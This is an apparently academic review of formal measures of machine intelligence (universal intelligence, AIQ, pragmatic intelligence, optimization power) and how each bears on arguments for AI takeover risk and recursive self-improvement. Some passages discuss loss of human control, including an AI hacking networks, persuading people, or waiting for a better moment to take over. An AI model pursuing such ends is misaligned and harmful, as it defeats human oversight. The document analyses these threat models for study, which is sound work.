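The test ranks simple learning programs in the order that experts expected, which is some evidence that the formula behaves sensibly when approximated. Legg and Veness point out that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct". They found it reassuring that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, and that minor changes to it made no qualitative difference.

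The last point has not held up completely. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments and got matching results for Freq and the Q-learning agents, but different values for MC-AIXI. The number of available actions also seemed to matter, contrary to the original report. He found the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine, and possibly too simple to reveal larger differences between agents. In a survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

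Later work tested deep reinforcement learning, which combines trial-and-error learning with neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two such methods with ordinary Q-learning. With enough training, all three reached a similar maximum AIQ, but after short training the differences were large, and the newer methods started lower. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) added a neural version of Q-learning. Neural networks only catch up with Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, on this test, so it is measuring something other than what has made AI so much more capable since then.

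The growth premise depends on a comparison with humans, which also looks awkward. Legg and Veness describe a related test in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial worlds of three to nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had a random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They may well be right, and the same could be true of environments made from random programs. Many programs of about 30 symbols in their own sample seemed incomprehensible to them.

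These experiments all tested agents that learn each environment from rewards, so they provide no direct evidence about language models. One could let a language model choose the action in every round of the BF environments, but at 10,000 programs and 100,000 rounds each, a single score would take a billion decisions. That score would measure how well the model learns patterns in meaningless symbols. Much of what a language model can do depends on what it has learned about language, software and people, and it could not use that knowledge when interacting with a random program with five symbols on its tape. A low AIQ would therefore be no reassurance about a modern system, and a high one would support the danger premise only with a further argument that skill at these games carries over to the outside world.

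## Weighting environments by simplicity and the gap from real-world ability

Υ is a weighted average over all computable environments, whereas the danger premise is only about the one that contains people. A machine's performance in that environment affects its Υ only in proportion to the environment's weight, which is tiny on any ordinary reference machine. A program for the laws of physics might be short, but one that also specifies the Earth, its computers and its inhabitants would be very long. If the shortest such program is a million bits long, flawless performance in our environment adds at most $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to the score. A high Υ is therefore a sign of danger only if machines that succeed in much simpler environments also tend to succeed in ours.

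*Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats this as a defect of the measure: almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. The figure of 100 is approximate because it depends on the reference machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives an exact version in which, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score.

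### Why environments cannot all count equally

Legg and Hutter cite Occam's razor as their reason for favouring simple environments, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it as a motive for the definition. Hibbard points out that the razor is a rule for choosing answers, while the programs in Υ are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, which a test would normally give more weight. But because there are infinitely many programs and the total weight is finite, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

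A tester who admits only a finite number of environments can weight them equally. Hibbard showed that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, provided that the environment never returns to a state it has left and the test ends before it runs out of new ones. Each environment here is a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for every state and action, and all tables with the same number of states have the same weight. Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states, which looks artificial, with the second law of thermodynamics, since a world in which something irreversible is always happening never repeats itself exactly. The result is related to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over all finite environments.

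To see why, suppose a test has two rounds, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, and the first action determines which of two states comes next. Each action in each of the three states has its own reward, so there are six rewards and 64 possible reward tables. An agent meets one of the six rewards in the first round and a different one in the second. Whatever the first reward was, the second is 1 in exactly half of the tables consistent with it. An agent that repeats a rewarded action and an agent that avoids it therefore both average 0.5 per round. Hibbard's general proof matches each table with others that differ from it in a single reward. The agent behaves identically in all of them until it reaches that reward, and it can never return to use what it learned.

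With equal weights of this kind, no machine could score higher than people, so the danger premise would never apply. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Favouring simple programs is one way to do that, but his theorem is no reason to prefer this to other weightings that favour regular environments.

### A different reference machine

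An environment's simplicity depends on the reference machine. On another machine, the three environments in the earlier example could have complexities 10, 4 and 2 instead of 2, 4 and 10. Agents A and B would still earn the same reward in each environment.

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
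| 4 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0563 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.2500 |
| Total | | | 0.057 | 0.307 |

A used to lead by 0.256 to 0.182. Now B has more than five times A's score.

Hibbard shows that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one arbitrary environment. For any environment, one can build a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it and every program for anything else starts with, say, ten zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than 0.001. An agent's score is therefore half of what it earns in the chosen environment, to within 0.001.

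Suppose the chosen environment is chess against a strong opponent. Deep Blue then scores close to 0.5, about the maximum, while most people score close to zero. Υ seemed to answer Müller and Cannon's point about harmless game-playing programs by giving such programs very low scores, but that answer depends on the reference machine. The one used here gives Deep Blue a high score even though anyone can unplug it.

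### Leike and Hutter's proof

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice of reference machine can change a policy's score almost arbitrarily. They replace the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with a universal prior, a more general weighting that gives every computable environment a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. Mixing the environments according to these weights produces a single environment called a universal mixture, ξ. A policy's score, Υ, is then its expected discounted reward in ξ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

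The proof relies on the fact that mixing a universal mixture with any chosen environment produces another universal mixture. For example, a blend of 0.1% ξ and 99.9% chess still gives every environment a positive weight, which is all the definition requires.

This is enough to ruin AIXI's score. AIXI, using ξ as its prior, takes some first action. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever after that action ("hell") and full reward forever after any other first action ("heaven"). In a blend of 99.9% of this environment and 0.1% ξ, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999, even one that only ever repeats a single action.

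One can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call a prior that strongly favours this environment dogmatic. Such a prior might, for example, make the environment 100 times as probable as ξ.

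1. While AIXI follows the policy, both environments produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. Nothing AIXI sees can change the odds of 100 to 1.
2. A departure earns something only if there is no punishment, which has a probability of 1 in 101. Its expected reward is therefore at most 1/101, or just under 0.01.
3. Following the policy earns the same in either environment. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from it, AIXI will follow it.

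With longer odds, AIXI follows the policy until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. Some computable policies score close to the minimum under the original ξ. If the dogmatic prior is built around one of these, AIXI copies it and also scores close to the minimum under ξ. But if the measure uses the dogmatic prior too, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and the policy it copies can score arbitrarily close to that. So every computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost maximally intelligent under some universal prior.

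Each of two differing policies does better than the other in some environment, so a tester can also rank them either way by putting enough weight on the right environment. The danger premise is therefore true or false of Υ only once a prior is chosen, and under some priors an idle machine is a counterexample. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which still uses the measure to discuss superintelligence, says the big crux is that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. The dependence on the prior is a more serious problem for the danger premise, because even a computer with unlimited time and memory would not remove it.

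### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any reference machine can run another's programs using a translation program of fixed length, c bits, so changing machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant.

This gives real protection for prediction, because the limit on how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes on a computable sequence is proportional to the sequence's complexity. Switching to another machine raises that limit by a fixed amount, which hardly matters if the sequence goes on forever. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for trained predictors, with constants that depend only on the two machines. According to the paper, these constants may be large because they grow exponentially with c.

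Changing an environment's complexity by c bits can multiply or divide its weight in Υ by up to $2^c$. In the example with A and B, complexities changed by at most 8 bits, and the resulting factor of up to 256 was enough to reverse the ranking. A translation program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, allows a factor of about $10^{301}$. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound rules out almost nothing.

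Mistakes can also be harder to discover when acting than when predicting. A forecaster sees the next day's weather whether or not the forecast was right, but an agent that expects hell behind a door never opens it, so it never learns that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter describe a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them. They attribute this to a lack of exploration and mention BayesExp, an agent that explores more. Averaged over time, BayesExp approaches the best value still achievable in every computable environment, regardless of the reference machine. However, it may do so by entering a trap where little is achievable any more. BayesExp also wouldn't fix the measure, because its own Υ still depends on the reference machine.

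### The search for a natural machine

Someone would have to build the hell machine deliberately. Legg and Veness accept that problematic reference machines exist, and call the measure's dependence on the choice of machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. They nevertheless expected a fairly simple and natural machine to behave sensibly. Their results with BF give this some support, but it is hard to define "natural" without already having a machine in mind.

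*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests choosing the machine with the fewest states. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a way of encoding programs, and it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. The treatise acknowledges that this does not solve the problem. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by having machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more probable. The natural machines would be the ones that came up most often in the long run, but he found that no stable long-run distribution exists.

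Averaging over all reference machines does not avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that priors over the set of all universal machines produce the same class of priors as single machines do. The tester would have to choose weights for the machines instead of choosing a machine.

Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, though somebody still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of these programs for their own bad examples. One example is the machine for a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow a given policy as long as the policy's expected value exceeds 0.001. Running the standard machine's programs on this machine takes only 10 extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the standard machine, the policy and the threshold,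 but the policy can be very short, such as "do nothing". A limit high enough to admit two ordinary programming languages would probably admit this machine too.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses induction on the condition that everyone can agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would pick because they expect others to pick it. Such a convention would be enough to avoid equivocation, because Υ would mean the same thing in every premise. But the agreement itself would give no reason to think that systems with high Υ are dangerous.

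### Weights fitted to our world

A more promising reply is to give up neutrality and give more weight to environments that resemble the real world. Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length. The physical world never repeats itself exactly, so people predict by noticing when a situation resembles an earlier one. Similarity is easier to recognise among numbers than among arbitrary symbols, and short programs that use arithmetic tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions.

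Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, goes further and leaves the weights open. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is relative to one set of weights for environments and another for goals. In the notation of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), it is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

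Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if a period of length |T| is a sensible time in which to pursue the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, τ would be 0 for farming over a single afternoon. V is the agent's expected reward for that goal over that period.

Suppose the city has a weight of 0.9 and the sea a weight of 0.1. In the city, delivering parcels has a weight of 0.8 and washing windows a weight of 0.2, and each task has one sensible period. A robot that earns 0.9 for parcels, 0.5 for windows and nothing at sea has a Π of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.738. If we swap the weights of the city and the sea, the robot's Π falls to 0.082.

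Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides what the agent achieves by the computing resources it uses. This would be a poor X for the danger premise. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 100 units of resources scores 0.009, while one that achieves 0.3 with 10 units scores 0.03, yet losing control to the more capable agent would be no less harmful because it used more resources. His measure of breadth has a similar drawback. It depends on how evenly an agent's efficiency is spread over situations, so an agent that is equally weak at everything counts as very broad.

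Fitted weights can still give a measure that is universal in Leike and Hutter's technical sense. Using the same mixing trick that caused the earlier problem, a tester can put 99.9% of the weight on environments like ours and spread the rest over all computable ones, and the result is a universal prior. But the measure would not be universal in Legg and Hutter's sense. They wanted a measure that did not depend on any culture or species, and these weights would reflect the circumstances of one species on one planet.

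That loss does little harm to the risk argument, which is about that species and that planet. A high Π with well-chosen weights would at least be evidence of ability here, unlike a high Υ. But Π is still an average. Suppose that 5% of the weight belongs to tasks that bear on human control, such as breaking into computer networks and persuading people. A system that is perfect at everything else but fails completely at these tasks scores 0.95. Another that earns 0.4 on everything else and is perfect at these tasks scores only 0.43, though it is clearly the more worrying system. A tester could move nearly all the weight to the tasks that bear on control, but the danger premise would then be close to true by definition, and the growth premise would need evidence that AI systems are improving at exactly those tasks.

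### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and a machine the same test, based on the theory behind Υ. Legg and Veness mention this comparison. The people were 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and the machine was a standard version of Q-learning.

Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells joined by randomly generated connections. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern and left rewards behind, positive from Good and negative from Evil. The player could see everything but did not know which character was which. The player had between 20 and 80 moves in each environment, 350 in all, to work out the pattern and collect as much reward as possible. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and random play would average zero.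 People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which character was Evil.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference well within chance. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex. With 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either, but it would probably not have missed a gap as large as the difference in real-world ability between a university lecturer and Q-learning.

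Some conditions favoured Q-learning, since Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had picked its two main settings from 400 combinations by trying them on environments of this kind. But people could carry experience from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time. The test also simplified the theory a good deal, since Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt the test was general enough and suspect the main fault lies in the weighting. Favouring simple programs makes very simple patterns common and, in their view, rules out rich interaction even in complex environments. They would give more weight to environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge.

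If X in the risk argument were the score on this test, Q-learning would already be about level with humanity. A program written specifically to detect repeating patterns would probably score far higher than both without threatening anyone. The test must be missing whatever lets people control so much of the world, since Q-learning controls none of it.

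## What universal intelligence implies about self-improvement

Taking Υ as X creates a problem for the growth premise, because Υ has an upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that Υ lies between 0 and 1 and that AIXI has the highest score, so at face value intelligence cannot explode. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. The limit on Υ rules out a singularity, but whether it also rules out an explosion depends on how far humans score below the maximum.

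### A scale with a top

Hutter starts with a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. The game has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and no player can be more intelligent than one who follows it. Faster computers would only play the same perfect games in less time.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to work through every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no practical computer could carry it out. Suppose perfect play scores 1, and at each time t the best program available scores t. The score rises steadily to 1 without exploding. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − t), a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the numbers go to infinity as t approaches 1. Chalmers worried that rescaling could make an explosion disappear, but this example shows that it can also create one. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. On that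 scale, a program that gains 0.001 is slightly more intelligent, and a perfect player is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more.

If the score t is the share of games won, the transformed score 1/(1 − t) is the average number of games the program plays for each one it fails to win. That may be the number that matters when a single failure is fatal. But on this scale, a program that went from one failure in a million games to one in a billion would have become a thousand times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

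The ceiling also means that Chalmers's chain of machines, in which each exceeds its creator by at least δ, must end. If the first machine has a Υ of 0.5 and δ is 0.01, at most 50 more machines can follow. If humans have more than half of AIXI's Υ, nothing can have twice the human Υ.

One of Hutter's two replies in defence of the explosion is that humans may be so far below the maximum intelligence that the rise towards it would look like an explosion to them. He thinks this likely, since worms, dogs and humans form a rising series and there is no good reason to expect it to stop at humans. Yet he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving goals, because behaviour that seems irrational often makes sense once somebody identifies the right goal. But how far humans are below the maximum depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's later proof implies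 that any computable policy comes close to the maximum under some choice of weights. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, then humans score close to the maximum on some versions of the measure.

The other reply is that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, an advantage of a "tiny epsilon" in Υ could decide who survives or who transforms the universe. This is plausible, especially as our own world has so little weight in Υ that even total success in it would barely change the score. But a machine could also gain a tiny epsilon by getting better at some toy environment. If small differences can matter enormously or not at all, Υ is a poor guide to danger, and the argument no longer depends on the "far more" in the growth premise.

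### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, it should double every two *subjective* years once computers do it. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

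Hutter argues that an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence. If an agent and its environment speed up together, their interaction stays the same. People simulated on an ever faster computer would notice only that the world outside was slowing down. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation. That should improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what any agent can learn from a fixed amount of information.

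Υ does not depend on an agent's speed or on how many copies of it are running. The environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes, so a program that answers in a second has the same Υ as one that gives the same answers after a century. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes running many more copies of a human-level system at much higher speed as one possible route to superintelligence. That route would leave each copy's Υ unchanged.

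*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the AI researcher Toby Walsh's argument that speed has its limits, since a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. But the review also says that a large speed advantage would make an AI very hard to control, which seems right for a system that already thinks as well as a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do more than two and a half years of thinking in a day. A measure of intelligence that leaves out speed misses one of the most plausible ways humans could lose control.

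### The agent outside the world

In the theory of Υ, an agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to alter the player. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

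Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the same picture in *Embedded Agency* and call the player Alexei. Alexei never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, so she can improve herself and other things can damage her. AIXI is like Alexei, while any real computer is like Emmy. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) argues that a clean boundary between agent and world assumes a fully formed agent, whereas real agents first have to form.

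Self-improvement is harder still to describe because a policy already covers every possible history. If a beginner will become a strong chess player after a thousand games, their policy includes the bad moves in the first game and the good moves in later ones. Υ measures the whole policy, so learning does not raise it. A program that rewrites its own code in response to what it observes does not raise its Υ either, because its behavior before and after the rewrite is part of a single policy.

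Saying that a machine "made itself more intelligent" could mean that it built a successor with a different policy, that its score is higher given what has happened to it so far, or that it does better with limited computing power. It cannot mean that one policy's Υ went up, because each policy's Υ is fixed.

### A better successor

Good's original story was about machines designing their successors. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, the story describes a feedback process in technological development, which may involve many AI systems, people and computers. No single program has to rewrite itself, but the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for making further ones. On this reading, the growth premise is easy to state: machine A designs B, B designs C, and Υ rises each time.

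But it is hard to see why A would score lower than B. The theory sets no limit on computing, and the environment does not change while A computes. A could therefore design B before making its first move, then simulate B and do whatever B would do, which would give A the same Υ as B. If A scores lower, either it is not disposed to do this or something prevents it, perhaps a lack of computing power or of data that only the outside world can provide. The interesting questions about self-improvement are therefore about data and computing power, which Υ leaves out.

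High Υ also need not make a machine good at designing machines, since environments as complicated as AI research have so little weight.

A may also be unable to verify that B is better. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves, for its own definition of general intelligence, that an agent with limited resources has no general way to certify that it or a modified successor meets the definition. The paper concludes that plans for self-improvement that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. This is only a limited obstacle, because a designer can try many changes and keep the ones that do better on tests, which the paper allows, and human engineers have never had certificates of general intelligence for their products. The certificate matters more to someone who wants a guarantee that each step is safe.

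### A score that depends on history

Another approach is to score an agent from its present position. Let h be everything that has happened to it so far. We can update the weight of each environment by how well it explains h, and count only the rewards still to come:

$$\Upsilon(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu \mid h)\, V_\mu^\pi(h)$$

Here $w(\mu \mid h)$ is the updated weight and $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ is the expected future reward in environment μ after history h. Unlike Υ, this score can change during an agent's life.

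An agent's score can rise without any learning, because it reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, one that rewards pressing a left button and one that rewards pressing a right button, and the agent has ten presses. An agent that learns tries the left button and switches if it gets no reward. At the start it can expect a reward for 95% of its presses, and after the first press, for 100% of the rest. An agent that always presses left starts at 50%. If its first press is rewarded, its score also jumps to 100%, although it has learned nothing. If the first press is not rewarded, its score falls to zero.

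It is better to test an experienced agent, with its memory intact, in new environments that keep their original weights. Its responses differ from a beginner's, so it counts as a new policy with its own Υ. This is close to what people mean when they say that training improved a model. *From AGI to ASI* similarly suggests comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data, because AIXI without that data is a method of learning and corresponds to an AI system's architecture and training method. A specialised system might beat even the trained AIXI on a narrow set of tasks, but it would eventually fall behind as the set became broader.

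Universal intelligence gives the growth premise a clear meaning, which is that systems with more experience have higher Υ. The premise may be false, though, because knowledge of subjects like chemistry or English is useless in the simple environments that dominate Υ, so a model could learn a vast amount about them with almost no gain in Υ.

### A score with limited computing power

The most promising version, in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), combines Υ with bounded optimality, an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. It limits a program to a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per action. If the program has no answer ready in time, a default action is used instead. At every step, the program outputs both an action and the program that will run next, which may be an improved version of itself.

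Speed now matters, because a program that runs too slowly has to take the default action. Self-improvement matters too, since better code can do more within the same limits. A can no longer imitate a better successor, because it may not have time to design one before it has to act.

However, Orseau and Ring score only the first program, and its score includes everything that its later versions earn, so the gains from a rewrite on day 100 already count on day 1. To state the growth premise, one has to score the day-100 program as if it were new and compare that score with the original's under the same limits. This makes sense, and it may be the best way to state the premise while staying close to Υ. The score still has a ceiling and depends on the choice of weights. It also leaves out better hardware, because the program cannot raise its own limits.

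One can allow for hardware by comparing programs with different computing limits, but growth in intelligence may then be slow. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. In a game with 30 possible moves at every turn, for example, a program that checks all continuations needs 30 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. The paper estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the program would see one move further roughly every 18 months, so its progress would be steady rather than explosive.

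Real AI systems do not work by brute force, and the paper attributes most breakthroughs to more efficient search. It leaves open whether capabilities will grow in proportion to computing power or much more slowly, and whether AI that speeds up AI research will make growth accelerate. It derives none of this from Υ, but uses the measure as background, with AIXI at the far end of the scale, and says this use is not literal. Its case for rapid growth is based on chips, investment, algorithms and research effort.

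### Putting the agent inside the world

A program with limited computing power still runs on a machine that nothing in its environment can alter. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two steps. They first let the environment change the agent's code and memory. The agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines which version results.

They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The agent becomes a part of the world, like a pattern of bits on a computer's tape, and gets as much computing power as the world gives it. Its value is

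$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time t, and ρ gives the probability that the world puts the agent in that state, given its earlier states. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history so far is, and the weights γ for the different times add up to 1. The score of a starting program is the value after its first state. The maximum length applies only to the starting program, which may later grow, acquire better hardware, or spread until the boundary between agent and world disappears.

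Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent may have to detect and avoid them. But in a quiet part of the grid, a block of four live cells lasts forever without doing anything, so an agent with that block as its heart gets a perfect score. The measure rewards anything that raises u, including sturdiness and luck.

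On this measure, the growth premise is again that the world turns a starting program into one that would have been a better starting program. This version also covers a machine that acquires a bigger computer. But the scores still cannot exceed 1, and nobody can calculate them, because ρ stands for the laws and contents of the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that their framework provides no way to compute ρ from an agent's observations. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

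Demski and Garrabrant survey unsolved problems and offer no measure, but one of the problems shows why a measure is hard to find. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so we can score him by asking what reward the game would have given for other button presses. Emmy is part of her world, so her choice is itself a fact about that world, and it is unclear what it means to change that fact and leave the rest alone.

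In one example, extra thinking makes an agent do worse. A program has to choose between $5 and $10. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and if it runs out of time, it takes the $10. A proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing" would therefore lead it to take the $5.

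1. If the program proved this statement, it would take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove that this is so.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, the program can therefore prove the statement itself.

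With enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10 it would take with less time. Nobody would build a machine like this on purpose, but it is a counterexample to the idea that an agent that reasons about itself always does better with more computing power.

A similar problem arises when an agent reasons about its successors. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach lets such an agent put off an important task forever.

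In more recent work that repairs parts of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter study a version that predicts its own actions and observations together, as products of the same world. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that only repeats each action back to it, if an adversary chooses the actions. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They prefer an older approach called reflective AIXI, which can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

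*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective AIXI. Its agents are uncertain about themselves as well as the world, and learn about both by predicting what they will see and do. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can then reason that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too. This improves on AIXI for worlds with several agents. It doesn't help with the growth premise, because the paper explicitly excludes the possibility that an agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

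*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent, and measures program lengths on that computer. The choice of reference machine is then no longer arbitrary, although applying this approach to a real agent would again require knowing how the universe computes.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence by a system's effects on its world. The system has a model of the world that includes itself. Its realised intelligence is how much it actually changes the probabilities of the different courses the world could take, and its potential is the largest such change available within its model. Either quantity can grow, since a system can gain influence or improve its model. But potential seems to depend on the system's own model, so a system that overestimates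 its options could score too high. Realised intelligence avoids this problem but creates another for the danger premise, because a machine that could take over the world and was waiting for a better moment would score low until it acted.

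## Optimization power, or how small a target is hit

A brilliant paperclip maximiser can have a Υ of 0, because universal intelligence counts rewards from outside and the maximiser has its own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's alternative, optimization power, uses the agent's own preferences. An agent scores well if it achieves an outcome that it ranks highly and that would almost never happen by chance. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a car. Randomly rearranging its parts would almost never produce something that could travel, let alone something as good as the original. For a person who wants to travel, a working car is therefore a very small target among the possible arrangements.

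### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns this idea into a number. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

Suppose there are a million equally weighted outcomes and the agent gets the one it ranks 1,000th. One in a thousand outcomes is at least that good, which gives a score of about 10 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so the outcome ranked 500th scores about 11 bits. The best outcome scores about 20 bits and the worst scores 0.

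The orthogonality thesis holds up better under this measure than under Υ, because the measure uses an agent's goal only to rank outcomes, so a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist can both score 20 bits. A few goals are exceptions, which the thesis allows for by saying "more or less any" goal. An agent that is equally happy with half of all outcomes and equally unhappy with the rest can never score more than 1 bit, however able it is. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that cared about every detail of the world, including the waste heat from its own work, could not optimise anything.

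The danger premise does worse, because bits do not measure stakes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch with two positions determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes 1 bit. Conversely, a reader of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) imagined a program that must output ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings qualify, so a few lines of code that print zeros achieve 9,999,999 bits. Writing a string that plays as pleasant music is much harder, but it scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

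Yudkowsky replied that printing zeros seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that does it. Someone who tried strings at random, and learned only whether each had passed, would find the music easier to produce. This defence of the measure is consistent, but the program that prints zeros remains a counterexample to the danger premise, because it achieves millions of bits of optimization and is harmless.

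### How to count the outcomes

The score depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose each of the best 1,000 outcomes out of a million is split into ten finer ones. There are then 10,000 good outcomes among 1,009,000, and the agent that landed at the edge of the best 1,000 scores only 6.7 bits for the same feat. If each of the other 999,000 outcomes is split into ten instead, the agent scores 13.3 bits.

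*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several variants, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did not act. Optimization power then depends on the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the best 1,000 outcomes have a total probability of 0.001, dividing them more finely does not change that total, so hitting this target still counts as about 10 bits of optimization.

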